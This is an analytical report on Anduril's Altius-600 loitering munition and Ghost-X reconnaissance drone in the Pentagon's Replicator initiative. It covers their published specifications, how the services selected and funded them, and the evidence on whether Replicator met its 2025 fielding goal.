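# Anduril's Altius-600 and Ghost-X drones in the Pentagon's Replicator initiative

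## What Replicator asked for and what the two drones do

Replicator was a US Department of Defense initiative to equip American forces with thousands of cheap uncrewed vehicles within two years. Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, launched it on 28 August 2023 to counter China's advantage in ships, missiles and troops. In November 2024 the Pentagon added two Anduril Industries aircraft to the systems it had selected. The Altius-600 is a small winged drone that can carry a warhead, and the Ghost-X is a small uncrewed helicopter for reconnaissance.

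Anduril is an American defence company founded by Palmer Luckey. Contrary Research, an investor-run site, describes a product range that includes missiles, rocket motors, aerial drones and autonomous submarines, supported by a common software platform called Lattice. Anduril designed the Ghost family itself and acquired the Altius in 2021 by buying Area-I, a smaller drone maker.

### The goal and the deadline

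Hicks announced the initiative in a speech to a defence industry conference. The aim, as quoted in The War Zone's *Replicator Is DoD's Big Play To Build Thousands Of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), was to field attritable autonomous systems "at a scale of multiple thousands, in multiple domains" within 18 to 24 months. Domains are where forces fight: air, land, the sea surface, underwater and space. The timeline meant fielding the systems between February and August 2025, and the Pentagon later treated August as the deadline.

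Hicks also gave no figure beyond "multiple thousands", no split between domains, and no quantity for any particular aircraft, since the Pentagon had not yet picked any. According to *Move Fast and Scale* (Hicks and Sherman, 2026), an account by Hicks and her former speechwriter, the phrase came from a small team that looked at what the armed services already had in their funded and proposed budgets and judged how much of it could mature in two years. The target therefore reflected what existing programmes might plausibly deliver as well as what commanders wanted. It can be used to judge Replicator as a whole, but not the Altius-600 or the Ghost-X alone.

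### A push on existing programmes

Nine days after the launch, Hicks gave a second speech, largely to explain Replicator. She said it was "not a new program of record", according to the Department of Defense's *Hicks Discusses Replicator Initiative* (2023). A programme of record is a formal, long-term purchase with its own place in the budget. She also ruled out a new bureaucracy and any request for new money in fiscal 2024.

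The Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps kept running their own drone programmes, and the Pentagon's leaders chose some of these to speed up. They tried to clear obstacles in testing, requirements and funding, and ran normally sequential approvals in parallel. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the military, coordinated the work. DIU's *Implementing the Department of Defense Replicator Initiative* (2023) calls Replicator a "DoD-wide process" and also allows for new systems where the services had gaps.

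Hicks had two reasons for this arrangement. First, a new programme would have met resistance, because senators who control defence spending had objected in July 2023 to giving the Pentagon blanket authority to start programmes outside the normal budget cycle. Second, Robert Gates, an earlier defence secretary, had used a central task force to rush surveillance equipment to Iraq and Afghanistan, and Hicks and Sherman think it did little to permanently change how the services bought things.

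Replicator's contribution is hard to isolate because both Anduril drones reached it through service programmes. The Ghost-X came through an Army effort to equip infantry companies, and the Altius-600 through a Marine Corps effort. The services might have received some of these aircraft without Replicator.

### "Attritable" and "loitering munition"

An attritable system is cheap enough that commanders accept a higher risk of losing it, a definition that closely follows the wording in the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026). *Attritable Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Milonas, Knight and Hundman, 2024), a survey for a Pentagon information centre, distinguishes attritable aircraft, which nobody sends out intending to lose, from "expendable" ones, whose loss is planned.

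Definitions of expendable and attritable aircraft use different numbers. On a US Air Force scale that Milonas and colleagues reproduce, an expendable aircraft flies once, while an attritable one flies between 1 and 100 times and costs $2 million to $20 million. Legislators working on drones that accompany crewed fighters proposed a cap of $3 million for expendable aircraft and $10 million for attritable ones. A 1999 Pentagon test report called the Predator drone attritable because each aircraft cost less than $3.5 million. These thresholds suit aircraft much larger than either Anduril drone, and as of 2024 the Pentagon had set no general standard of service life or reliability for attritable aircraft. At the first meeting of Replicator's steering group, in September 2023, one of the armed services wanted a clear definition that would not conflict with its other modernisation plans. In Replicator,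 "attritable" describes a commander's attitude to losing a drone more than the drone's price or lifespan.

A loitering munition is an armed drone that circles until a target is found, then strikes by flying into it. Troops can launch one before they know exactly where the target is, which would not be useful with an ordinary shell. The Portfolio Acquisition Executive Marine Corps (2026), the office that buys such weapons for the Marines, wants "organic, loitering, beyond-line-of-sight precision strike". "Organic" means the unit owns the weapon and doesn't have to request aircraft or artillery from elsewhere.

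The label "attritable" therefore applies differently to the two Anduril drones. An armed Altius is destroyed when it strikes, so on the Air Force's scale it would count as expendable, or at best as the low end of attritable. The Ghost-X is attritable in the stricter sense, because its operators expect it back but can tolerate losing some. Counting both simply as "systems" obscures this difference. A thousand loitering munitions can make at most a thousand attacks, while a fleet of a thousand Ghost-Xs can fly every day and shrinks only when drones are lost to the enemy, weather or accidents.

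### The Altius-600 and its relatives

Altius stands for Agile Launched, Tactically-Integrated Unmanned System. The aircraft launches from a tube, and its straight wings and inverted-V tail unfold as it leaves. *Anduril ALTIUS* (Parsch, 2024), an entry in a directory of American missiles, gives a length of one metre and a wingspan of 2.54 metres. Crews have launched it from Black Hawk helicopters, C-130 transports, light ground vehicles and the weapons bay of another drone, the XQ-58A Valkyrie. Unarmed versions can land on their bellies on flat ground and fly again.

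The aircraft weighs 20 to 27 pounds (9 to 12 kilograms), including a payload of typically three to seven pounds, according to The War Zone's *Our First Look At An ALTIUS-600M Loitering Munition Detonating*. The payload can be a camera, a jammer, a radio relay or equipment for intercepting signals. A caption in a later War Zone article lists 27 pounds as the payload, but the article's text gives it as the total weight.

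Area-I advertised a maximum range of 276 miles (444 kilometres) and an endurance of at least four hours. The two figures appear to describe the same flight, since 276 miles is 240 nautical miles, the distance an aircraft covers in four hours at 60 knots. Parsch, who warns that his sources vary, lists a cruising speed of 60 kilometres an hour. At that speed an aircraft would cover only 240 kilometres in four hours, so somebody has probably mistaken knots for kilometres per hour. If so, the advertised range is for a straight one-way flight with no time for circling. Each hour of loitering would reduce the range by about 69 miles, and an unarmed Altius that had to return could fly out 138 miles at most.

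Four names are in circulation, and the letter M, presumably for "munition", marks the armed versions.

| Version | Role | Weight | Payload or warhead | Range | Endurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altius-600 | Unarmed, reusable | 20–27 lb | Typically 3–7 lb | 276 miles | 4 hours or more |
| Altius-600M | Armed, one-way | 20–27 lb | Warhead weight undisclosed | Undisclosed at launch; Janes gives 440 km (273 miles) | Undisclosed |
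| Altius-700 | Unarmed, larger | Not given | Larger than the 600's | 310 miles | More than 2 hours |
| Altius-700M | Armed, one-way, anti-armour | Up to 65 lb | 33 lb warhead | 100 miles | 75 minutes |

The second row has a gap because Anduril disclosed no range for either armed version when it unveiled them in 2022, as Aviation Week's *Anduril Introduces Loitering Munition Warheads For Altius Drones* noted. The company did claim that the 600M had twice the range and loitering time of its competitors. Janes, the defence publisher, gives the 600M a range of 440 kilometres, which is practically the unarmed aircraft's figure. That may be correct, but using the unarmed range led to an error with the larger model. The War Zone first gave the 700M a range of 310 miles, which is the unarmed 700's range, and Anduril's own figure turned out to be 100 miles. The 600M should lose less range, since its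 total weight matches the unarmed version's and its warhead probably replaces a sensor of similar mass. Until Anduril publishes a number, 276 miles is best treated as an upper limit for the armed aircraft.

The Pentagon very likely selected the 600M, the loitering munition, although its statement, carried in U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks Announces Additional Replicator All-Domain Attritable Autonomous* (2024), used the name "Altius-600". That name is ambiguous, and EX2, a trade outlet, applies it to both a loitering munition and a reconnaissance platform. But the Pentagon named the aircraft while describing how it was "scaling loitering munitions", placed it in the Marine Corps programme for such weapons, and paired it with AeroVironment's Switchblade 600, another loitering munition. The purchase could still have included some unarmed aircraft, because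 the two kinds work together.

The War Zone's *Our First Look At The ALTIUS-700M Loitering Munition Obliterating A Target* (2024) describes a 2023 Anduril demonstration in which one soldier controlled an unarmed Altius-600 and a 600M through Lattice. The two aircraft searched for signals of interest and positively identified an anti-aircraft missile site. The soldier marked it as hostile and authorised the 600M to strike, and the software then redirected the unarmed aircraft to inspect the damage. In an Army trial the year before, a single operator handled four waves of seven Altius-600s against simulated enemy positions.

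The autonomy in these tests covered flying, searching and coordinating. Anduril says "a human operator maintains custody of key decisions", including the order to strike, after which onboard software handles the final attack. But the company also claimed that the operator of a 700M keeps control over "terminal execution". The two descriptions do not fully agree, and they leave unclear whether an operator can call off the dive in its last seconds. Operators can run the Altius on government-owned software, so a Marine Corps aircraft need not use Lattice.

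### The Ghost-X

The Ghost-X looks like a stripped-down model helicopter, with one main rotor and a tail rotor, while most small drones have four or more rotors. According to Defense Daily's *Unmanned Systems*, Anduril chose a single rotor for the earlier Ghost 4 because it puts less load on each square metre of air the blades sweep, which saves power and reduces noise. The aircraft packs into a rifle case. Anduril states that one person can assemble it without tools in under two minutes, and it needs only a small clearing because it takes off and lands vertically. An Anduril official told Janes that it was meant to fill the gap between short-endurance quadcopters and fixed-wing reconnaissance drones.

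Its published performance has crept upwards:

- **September 2023:** 75 minutes of flight on two batteries and a 20-pound payload, in C4ISRNET's *Anduril announces Ghost-X with more payload capacity, longer flights* (2023). An undated product page from Anduril has the same two figures, with a range of 15.5 miles (25 kilometres) and a maximum take-off weight of 55 pounds.
- **September 2024:** 90 minutes, 25 kilometres and 25 pounds, in the company description carried by ASDNews' *Ghost-X Selected for US Army's Company Level sUAS* (2024).
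- **October 2024:** 80 to 90 minutes, up to 15 miles and 25 pounds or less, in DefenseScoop's *Army moves to rapidly field Anduril's Ghost-X drones via Replicator*, which cites a company specification sheet.

DefenseScoop's 25-pound payload is therefore Anduril's own figure and is more recent than the 20 pounds given at the launch, though it contradicts the product page. It is unclear what changed on the aircraft. Army Recognition's *U.S. Army's Ghost X drone blends high-tech recon with emerging Indo-Pacific deterrence* still puts it under 55 pounds. At that limit, the larger payload leaves 30 pounds for the airframe and batteries, down from 35, yet the advertised endurance went up. Anduril may have found better batteries or a lighter structure, or it may never have meant the payload and endurance figures to hold on the same flight. It gives no test conditions for either, so a buyer would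 be unwise to expect 90 minutes from a Ghost-X carrying its full load.

The Ghost-X's range is probably limited more by its radio link than by its batteries. Janes lists a baseline range of 12 kilometres and an extended range of 25, and C4ISRNET mentions an optional long-range communications kit. Either range would meet the Army's immediate need, which was to replace the older Raven drone for scouting up to 10 kilometres from the launch site, according to *US DoD announces new round of Replicator unmanned aerial vehicle selections* (Rosenberg, 2024). The Altius-600's advertised range is almost eighteen times the Ghost-X's.

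Lattice automates much of the Ghost-X's mission planning, airspace management and flying. The Army wants the aircraft for reconnaissance, surveillance and target acquisition, which means finding targets for other weapons, so any decision to fire comes later. Anduril advertises several layers of navigation and communications equipment for places where signals are weak or jammed. Defense One's *Newest Replicator drones proven on battlefields of Ukraine* cites an unnamed source who went further, describing groups of drones that pass data along a chain and shift position when a jammer cuts a link. The source also said that Ukrainian forces had used the Ghost-X since the first weeks of Russia's 2022 invasion. Anduril launched the Ghost-X in September 2023, so those aircraft were presumably earlier Ghosts, and it is uncertain how much of the anti-jamming account applies to the model the Army chose.

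## How the drones were chosen and who paid for them

The Pentagon began choosing drones for Replicator in autumn 2023, with a deadline it had already made public. The fullest account of what followed is by Hicks and Sherman, neither of whom is neutral. Hicks created the initiative and approved its selections, and Sherman proposed its name. Hicks now also works in the private sector as a company director and adviser. Their history quotes Christian Brose, then a senior Anduril executive, telling Replicator's anonymous critics to help or keep quiet. They are the best available source on procedure, which few outsiders saw, but their judgement that it worked needs support from elsewhere. They also admit that they know only the public record after January 2025.

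### From a commander's request to an approved purchase

INDOPACOM and other regional commands first told the Pentagon what they lacked, and some brought lists of drones they had already tried. The services then nominated systems from their own programmes. Staff at DIU and elsewhere matched the nominations to the needs and checked how many aircraft each manufacturer could produce, what each aircraft would probably cost, and which existing contracts the Pentagon could use to order them. Other officials worked out the cost of buying and fielding each system and looked for money to fill funding gaps.

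The results went to a steering group that met every quarter under Hicks and Admiral Christopher Grady, then Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Grady could settle questions about military requirements, and Hicks could direct money and remove policy obstacles. DIU's director, Doug Beck, chaired a working group that met about once a month.

These steps normally happen one after another and can take one to two years. The Replicator staff had from late September to December 2023. They saved much of the time on approvals. Ordinarily a regional command, the Joint Staff and a service each confirm in turn that a drone meets an agreed need, passing a memo between offices for weeks. For Replicator, all three settled this on one secure call. Meanwhile, DIU studied the factories and budget staff looked for money without waiting for a final list. Some steps must still have happened in order, since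 nobody could assess a production line before a service had nominated the drone.

Hicks insisted that this was different from "concurrency", the Pentagon's term for starting to build a weapon before its design is finished. Concurrency was easy to avoid with the Ghost-X and the Altius-600 because both aircraft already existed.

Hicks approved the first group of systems shortly before Christmas 2023. In May 2024, the Pentagon named only one of them, AeroVironment's Switchblade 600, and described the rest as uncrewed boats, drones and counter-drone equipment. Hicks had sent some nominations back for more development or analysis. Some of those returned in the second group, Replicator 1.2, but most of that group was new. Hicks and Sherman do not say whether the Anduril aircraft were new or had been sent back earlier.

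Hicks approved Replicator 1.2 in summer 2024, but the Army did not name the Ghost-X as a winner of its own competition until 11 September. Hicks therefore probably approved the Army's programme before the Army picked the aircraft, although the Army may already have had favourites by the summer. The public announcement of 13 November, which U.S. Indo-Pacific Command reposted, is consistent with this order because it lists the Army's company-level "effort, which has selected" the two drones.

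The other Army drone was the C-100, made by Performance Drone Works. Replicator 1.2 also included the Air Force's Enterprise Test Vehicle, a drone that Anduril and three other companies were building competing prototypes of. The rest was software for coordinating large numbers of drones, plus classified systems that included cheap long-range strike weapons and uncrewed vessels. The Pentagon said it had considered more than 500 firms and given contracts to more than 30, three-quarters of them from outside the traditional defence industry. Those totals cover hardware, software and major subcontracts in both groups, so they are a poor guide to how much competition the Ghost-X or the Altius-600 faced.

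### The Army's route to the Ghost-X

The Army wanted a drone of this kind before Replicator existed. In June 2023, two months before Hicks's speech, it approved a directed requirement for one, an order to buy available equipment quickly, before there is a formal long-term programme.

When it announced the winners, the U.S. Army (2024) said it had evaluated proposals, held flight demonstrations and decided within five months of first asking industry what was available. It therefore first asked in about April 2024, ten months after the requirement. Both winners were already on DIU's Blue UAS list of commercial drones approved for military use. The Army placed the order through a ten-year contract run by the Defense Logistics Agency, the Pentagon's supply organisation.

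The order was small compared with the fleet of older Raven drones it was meant to replace. The Army had reportedly fielded close to 4,000 Ravens by 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Army Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems Programs* (2026). The Army now calls the company-level category Medium-Range Reconnaissance. It has since given AeroVironment a contract as well, so Anduril has two competitors in the programme. Drones in this category must be able to fly for at least 30 minutes, well within the endurance Anduril advertises for the Ghost-X.

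### What $14.4 million bought

The Army valued the first order at $14.417 million but did not say how many drones it included. Defense Daily's *Army Taps Anduril, Performance Drone Works For Company-Level Small Drone Program* reported that the two companies would build a total of 48. That works out to about $300,000 per drone.

That figure is an average across two manufacturers, and neither the Army nor Defense Daily gives the split. If each company supplied 24 drones and a Ghost-X cost twice as much as a C-100, the same total would work out to about $400,000 per Ghost-X and $200,000 per C-100. If the C-100 cost twice as much instead, the prices would be reversed.

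It is also unclear what the Army counted as one of the 48. Defense Daily calls them drones, but the Army often buys small drones as "systems", which can contain several aircraft. In its programme for small first-person-view drones, for example, each system has six. General James Rainey, then head of Army Futures Command, said the company-level requirement treated the drone "as a system, not just an air vehicle". If each system had two aircraft, the average price would fall to about $150,000 per aircraft, and part of that would presumably pay for controllers, cameras, batteries or training. The Army's announcement does not list what was included.

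If the count of 48 is right, the Army paid an average of $300,000 per system, but it would be a mistake to quote that as the price of a Ghost-X. The Congressional Research Service notes that some critics think the Army pays too much for small drones compared with commercial models and those used in Ukraine, but this order is too poorly documented to show whether that is true of the Ghost-X.

### The Marine Corps route to the Altius-600

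The Altius-600 entered Replicator through Organic Precision Fires, the Marine Corps programme to give units their own loitering munitions. The Pentagon promised only "fielding and expanded experimentation", and General Eric Smith, the Commandant of the Marine Corps, said the trials would inform later stages of the programme. Marines would receive some aircraft, but the Corps had not committed to the Altius-600 as a standard weapon.

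Neither the Marine Corps nor Anduril appears to have published a contract, a value or a quantity for this purchase. Three sets of public records look as though they might fill the gap:

- In April 2024 the Marine Corps gave Anduril, AeroVironment and Teledyne FLIR contracts with a combined ceiling of $249 million, and Anduril's first order was worth about $6.5 million, according to a listing on HigherGov, a site that tracks government contracts. These were for Organic Precision Fires-Light, a smaller weapon that infantry can carry on foot.
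- A later Anduril award is for the same smaller category. ASDNews' *Anduril Awarded $23.9M Contract for USMC Organic Precision Fires-Light Program* (2026) describes an order for more than 600 Bolt-M drones, which works out at under $40,000 each. The Bolt-M is a different aircraft, so neither the number nor the price applies to the Altius-600.
- In October 2025 the Air Force gave Anduril a contract that does cover the Altius-600. UAS Vision's *Anduril Gets $50M USAF ALTIUS-600 Support Contract* puts the ceiling at $50 million, of which the Air Force committed only $1.785 million at the start. The work includes buying and supporting the aircraft and fitting it to various platforms. The notice does not mention Replicator or the Marines, and the award came after Replicator's deadline.

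The Marine Corps' development budget for fiscal 2026, as summarised in HigherGov's *USMC Ground Combat/Supporting Arms Systems*, makes the Light weapon the near-term focus of Organic Precision Fires and does not list the Altius-600. By contrast, Breaking Defense's *Pentagon announces 4 drones, loitering munitions now under Replicator* (2024) describes the programme as centred on Anduril's aircraft. The contracts and the budget suggest that the Altius-600 was a side purchase for trials.

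The trials have not settled the choice either. In April 2026 the Portfolio Acquisition Executive Marine Corps asked companies to propose a larger weapon, Organic Precision Fires-Medium, which troops on foot could launch against armoured vehicles. The office planned to award a limited number of prototype agreements in fiscal 2027. Anduril could offer a version of the Altius but would have to compete with other companies.

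### What Replicator and DIU contributed

Doug Bush, then the Army's head of acquisition, said the Army would have bought the Ghost-X without Replicator. "That was a program we were going to do anyway," he said in September 2024, as quoted in Federal News Network's *DoD adds new drones, software enablers under Replicator*. The contract was in place and production had begun. He also mentioned the interest from Replicator and DIU, but the quotation ends before he explains what difference it made.

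The Army announced that DIU had provided additional funding to accelerate the programme. Eric Pahon, a Pentagon spokesman, told Breaking Defense that the department would use extra money to speed up production and deliveries of the newly announced systems, and that attention from senior leaders would remove bureaucratic barriers. Neither the Army nor Pahon gave an amount. The Army also has not published the schedule and quantity it had planned before Replicator, which are needed to measure the gain. The evidence suggests that Replicator sped up the Ghost-X purchase and perhaps enlarged it, but the Army would probably have bought company-level drones anyway.

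Replicator may have made more difference to the Altius-600. Smith credited the initiative with helping Marines to experiment, and the Corps' published contracts and budget were for a smaller weapon. Army Times' *Pentagon announces new batch of drones for Replicator program* (2024) reported Anduril's statement that it was "rapidly" increasing Altius production to meet the Pentagon's demand. This suggests that some of the purchase would not have happened without Replicator, but that can't be confirmed without a contract or an earlier Marine Corps plan for comparison.

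DIU, which Hicks called the "engine room" of Replicator, coordinated the work and ran competitions for much of the software that links the drones, but it did not buy the two drones in the ordinary sense. For Replicator 1.2, the second group of systems, Hicks required whoever nominated a piece of hardware to find the money for it. This rule did not apply to the linking software. DIU paid for the initial solicitations, the competitions in which companies submit offers, for almost all of the second group.

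That rule is not fully consistent with the Army's statement that DIU had helped to fund its programme, or with Pahon's promise of extra money for production. DIU may have given the Army only the solicitation money that Hicks and Sherman describe, or it may also have paid for some aircraft. Either way, the order was an Army order on a Defense Logistics Agency contract. For the Altius-600 there is no contract to check. The Marine Corps probably paid for it, but the only evidence is that it was the sponsor.

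### Where the money came from

In March 2024 Hicks said Replicator would cost around $500 million in each of fiscal 2024 and 2025, or about $1 billion in total (DefenseScoop, 2024). She had earlier described it as about 0.5 percent of the defence budget. The two figures cannot both describe the same sum, because 0.5 percent of a budget of more than $800 billion is over $4 billion.

The Pentagon had trouble finding the first $500 million because it had submitted its 2024 budget before Replicator existed. Its financial chief, Mike McCord, wanted Congress to add the full amount to the 2024 spending bill, according to Breaking Defense. But Congress was months late passing that bill, so the Pentagon also tried reprogramming, which means moving money Congress approved for one purpose to another. It sent the request on 31 January 2024, according to Defense Daily's *Congress Considering DoD Reprogramming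 to Ramp Up, Accelerate Replicator*, and press reports put the amount at $300 million.

Some in Congress worried that Replicator would take money from other programs. At a hearing in October 2023, Mike Gallagher, a Republican congressman, had warned against taking it from long-range anti-ship missiles, which American forces would also need against China. Hicks replied that the Pentagon had never considered such trades. She and Sherman said the money came from less important accounts where funds were going unspent.

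In March 2024 Congress passed the 2024 act, with "more than" $200 million for Replicator. If this money was separate from the $300 million, the two amounts add up to the $500 million that Hicks wanted. C4ISRNET's *Replicator gets $200 million in newly released defense spending bill* (2024) described them as a "two-track" approach, and the Congressional Research Service wrote in January 2026 that the Pentagon had "additionally" secured the $200 million.

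The two figures probably cover largely the same money. Hicks and Sherman explain that Senate appropriators cancelled funding in the accounts offered in the reprogramming request and put that money into the 2024 act for Replicator. This spared the Pentagon a slow review by four committees. The published figure was deliberately lower than the real one, because a full breakdown would have given clues about which kinds of drone the Pentagon was buying.

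An official statement from the time supports them. The Department of Defense's *Deputy Secretary of Defense Hicks Announces First Tranche of Replicator Capabilities* (2024) put the 2024 total at about $500 million, of which about $300 million came from the appropriations act "supporting the Department's reprogramming request". The remaining $200 million or so came from other Pentagon sources, so the popular sum reaches the right total by coincidence. Hicks's own department issued the statement, so it is not fully independent of her later history, but it came out two years earlier, when members of Congress could easily have contradicted it.

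Replicator had more trouble with funding in its second year. The Pentagon requested about $500 million for fiscal 2025, and Senate appropriators recommended the full amount. But Congress failed to pass a regular defence budget and instead funded the Pentagon for the whole year through a continuing resolution, which largely holds spending to the previous year's amounts and purposes. That is a serious problem for an initiative meant to expand production.

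On 4 July 2025, the president signed a large budget reconciliation law that included $500 million for "preventing delays in delivery of attritable autonomous military capabilities" and for accelerating such systems. Hicks and Sherman believe that this replaced the missing 2025 money, which is plausible because the amount and purpose match. But the law was signed only eight weeks before the deadline at the end of August. The money could have kept a production line running or covered orders already placed, but it could have done little to get new drones to troops in time. Hicks and Sherman also estimate that the law put $4 billion to $8 billion into expanding the kinds of systems in Replicator. They base this estimate on their own reading of the budget lines and do not expect the Pentagon or Congress to confirm it.

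Nobody has published how much of the $1 billion went to Anduril's two aircraft. Sponsors had to pay for second-group hardware, so some or all of the cost may have come from Army and Marine Corps accounts outside that total. Dividing $1 billion by "multiple thousands" of systems therefore doesn't give a usable price for either drone.

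## How many drones arrived and why outsiders cannot check

Hicks promised to field "multiple thousands" of systems by the end of August 2025, but the Pentagon probably missed that goal. Troops had received hundreds by about June, with thousands more on order, and deliveries would have had to become several times faster to meet the deadline. The officials who gave these figures did not break them down by aircraft, which makes it even harder to tell how many Altius-600s and Ghost-Xs arrived.

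### What officials have said

The main figure comes from T.S. Allen, a former director of Replicator 1 at DIU, who spoke at a public discussion on 21 August 2025. According to the transcript, Brookings Institution's *Replicator and Beyond* (2025), his team had delivered "hundreds of drones to war fighters" by the time he left and put "thousands more on contract". Hicks and Sherman date his departure to June 2025, so his figures date from two to three months before the deadline. Allen was proud of the programme and called the result "sort of mission accomplished", which makes his "hundreds" more believable because it falls short of the goal he was defending.

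Several later reports repeat Allen's figure. In January 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that the Pentagon had fielded "only hundreds" of systems by summer 2025, citing one former official. The citation links to the Brookings event, so the official is almost certainly Allen. The report leaves out the thousands he said were on order and applies his June figure to the whole summer. The Washington Times (2025) quoted an earlier version of the same report in November. DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative — but questions linger* mentions "several current and former defense officials", but it names only Allen as giving a total.

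Sarah Pearson, DIU's director of commercial engagement, said on 28 August 2025 that AeroVironment had delivered "hundreds" of Switchblade 600s to a customer that had fielded them, according to Aviation Today (2025). She would not name the customer. Her figure is more recent than Allen's, but it covers only one weapon. In June 2024, General James Mingus, then the Army's vice chief of staff, told a congressional hearing that the Army would field more than 1,000 Switchblade 600s over the next year, according to Defense Daily's *Army Plans To Field More Than 1,000 Switchblade 600 Attack Drones*. If Pearson's customer was the Army, the service was probably still short of that number 14 months later.

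Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sounded more positive. His written testimony to the Senate of 18 June 2025, *FY26 Written Posture Statement* (Hegseth, 2025), credited Replicator 1 with "enormous strides toward delivering and fielding multiple thousands of unmanned systems", a passage that Hicks and Sherman quote. The next day The Washington Times (2025) reported him as saying that Replicator had already fielded thousands. In the written testimony he claimed only progress toward doing so.

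Hicks and Sherman wrote in June 2026 that they "cannot say for sure" whether industry delivered enough by the August 2025 deadline or, if it fell short, why. They maintain that Replicator was on track when Hicks left office in January 2025 and think it may have reached its goal since the deadline.

### Deliveries or orders

The Pentagon classified its exact target, and some executives with Replicator contracts told The Washington Times that even they did not know it. Air Force Times' *The Pentagon's 'Replicator' drone bonanza faces an uncertain future* gave the best public figure in January 2025, reporting that the Pentagon planned to deliver 2,500 to 3,000 systems. That figure apparently came from a congressional aide. If it is right, Allen's "hundreds" (200 to 999) were 7 to 40 percent of the plan.

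The verdict depends on what one counts:

| What counts | Best estimate | "Multiple thousands"? |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered by about June 2025 | 200–999 | No |
| Delivered by the end of August 2025 | Unknown, probably under 2,000 | Probably not |
| Delivered or on contract by about June 2025 | At least 2,200 | Yes |
| Delivered by June 2026 | Unknown | Possibly, but late |

The estimate in the second row is based on the pace of deliveries. The first systems reached troops in May 2024, according to Breaking Defense's *First Replicator systems delivered to users, Hicks says* (2024). Fewer than 1,000 deliveries over the next 13 months would average less than 80 a month. Reaching even 2,000 by the end of August would have taken at least 1,000 more in under three months, or more than 330 a month. Production can speed up, but a fourfold increase is large. Pearson's remark also makes a total of 2,000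 less likely, because the Switchblade 600 was supposed to make up over half of the total and still numbered in the hundreds three days before the deadline.

Hicks promised to field systems, so deliveries are a fairer measure than orders. Orders give manufacturers a reason to hire workers and expand factories, which was one of Replicator's aims, but commanders can't use drones until they arrive. Even then, a unit must train with its drones before they are ready. It is reasonable to credit Replicator with thousands of orders, as long as they aren't counted as drones in the field.

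### What is known about the two Anduril drones

Allen mentioned both aircraft but gave no number for either. He said Replicator had supplied one Army brigade with "a bunch" of Ghost-Xs, along with C-100s and Switchblade 600s. The brigade's commander had no modern drones when he took over a year earlier. By May 2025 he was telling the Replicator office that these systems had been among his most lethal in recent exercises, and his staff then spent about an hour listing what still needed fixing.

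That is good evidence that some Ghost-Xs reached troops before the deadline. But the commander had just shown his Replicator drones to Hegseth in Poland. Drones there count towards a worldwide total but don't help INDOPACOM until someone moves them to the Pacific.

The evidence is weaker for the Altius-600. Allen's remark appears in the automated transcript as "Obviously about Altius-600 loitering munitions for the Marine Corps, which was huge". "About" is probably a transcription error for "bought". If so, he confirmed a purchase but not a delivery, and "huge" could refer to the purchase's importance or its size. The phrase "loitering munitions" supports the view that the Marines were getting the armed version.

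The reported plan puts a rough upper limit on the number of Anduril drones. If more than half of at most 3,000 systems were Switchblades, fewer than 1,500 were left for everything else, including both Anduril models, the C-100, uncrewed boats and the classified systems. Neither Anduril model could therefore have been planned in the thousands. The Ghost-X share may have been very small, since the Army's first order was reportedly for 48 drones split between two companies.

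To judge either purchase, an outsider would need to know how many drones were ordered, how many the service had accepted by August 2025, and which units received them. Allen, Pearson and Hegseth gave none of this information for the Altius-600. For the Ghost-X, Allen established only that one unnamed brigade had received some.

### The Wall Street Journal's account of the delays

On 26 September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Replicator was behind schedule and that the Pentagon had moved it to a new organisation, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) (summarised in Taipei Times, 2025). The Journal's sources said that some systems were unreliable and that others were too expensive or too slow to build in the numbers required. Of about a dozen systems under consideration, three were still in development when the Pentagon selected them. Responsible Statecraft, a publication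 critical of the programme, quotes the Journal as saying that some systems were "unfinished or existed only as a concept".

Officials had also bought uncrewed boats from BlackSea Technologies before fully understanding the boats' limits. The boats were not designed for long missions in the Pacific. The Pentagon was struggling to find software that could control large numbers of drones from different manufacturers.

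Many of these problems appeared during a drill in California in August 2025. A BlackSea boat lost its steering and drifted, and software on several boats failed to identify targets correctly. A technical fault delayed the launch of an Anduril aerial drone. The Taipei Times does not name the model, and Anduril was also building a prototype for the Air Force's Enterprise Test Vehicle, so the fault is not evidence against the Altius-600 or the Ghost-X.

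Replicator's managers had already conceded much of this in public. At the Brookings event, Aditi Kumar, a former DIU deputy director, said the team had knowingly bet on new systems and new manufacturers, some of which might not reach "hundreds or thousands in your time frame". She also wished she had thought about software earlier, because in August 2023 "we all went to hardware". She said controlling more than about 30 drones together is much harder than controlling fewer. Allen recalled that just collecting the Pentagon's scattered data took about six months.

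Kumar sees failures in trials as a normal part of testing, and she is right when the system is a prototype. Choosing three unfinished systems for a program with a two-year schedule is harder to defend, given Hicks's assurance that Replicator would avoid concurrency, which means starting production before development is finished.

The Washington Times' anonymous sources offered several other explanations for the shortfall:

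- The normal purchasing process was too slow to get from a contract to drones in the field within two years.
- DIU favoured companies new to defence, some of which had only prototypes.
- Natural disasters, including wildfires in California, may have interrupted production.
- The Trump administration treated Replicator as a leftover from its predecessor and gave it low priority in early 2025.
- The armed services cut back their purchases during the change of administration, and DIU had to buy drones itself to compensate.

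Hicks and Sherman partly support the third explanation. They cite a March 2025 earnings call in which AeroVironment reported shutdowns caused by wind and fire in Southern California. AeroVironment's Switchblade 600 made up so much of the plan that problems at that one company could have delayed the overall total. The low-priority claim comes from a single former official, and Hegseth's praise in June 2025 counts somewhat against it. The prototype explanation does not fit the Ghost-X or the Altius-600, because both were already flying when the Pentagon chose them. Any delay to these two more likely came from funding, contracts or factory capacity.

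### The dispute over secrecy

Complaints about secrecy began within months of the launch. In December 2023 Politico ran an article with "Disorganized and Confusing" in its headline, reporting that lawmakers and industry executives were criticising the initiative. At least three of the executives had attended an off-the-record meeting with Hicks days earlier. Hicks and Sherman reply that several chief executives, including some who had been at the meeting, called DIU's director to say the article was misleading.

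The critics had a point about the early months. Air Force Times reported that Hicks announced Replicator without a full plan for discussing it publicly, and that her staff "wasn't entirely sure how it would work". But Politico's article appeared the same week Hicks approved the first systems, so it is poor evidence of how well the Pentagon managed the next 20 months.

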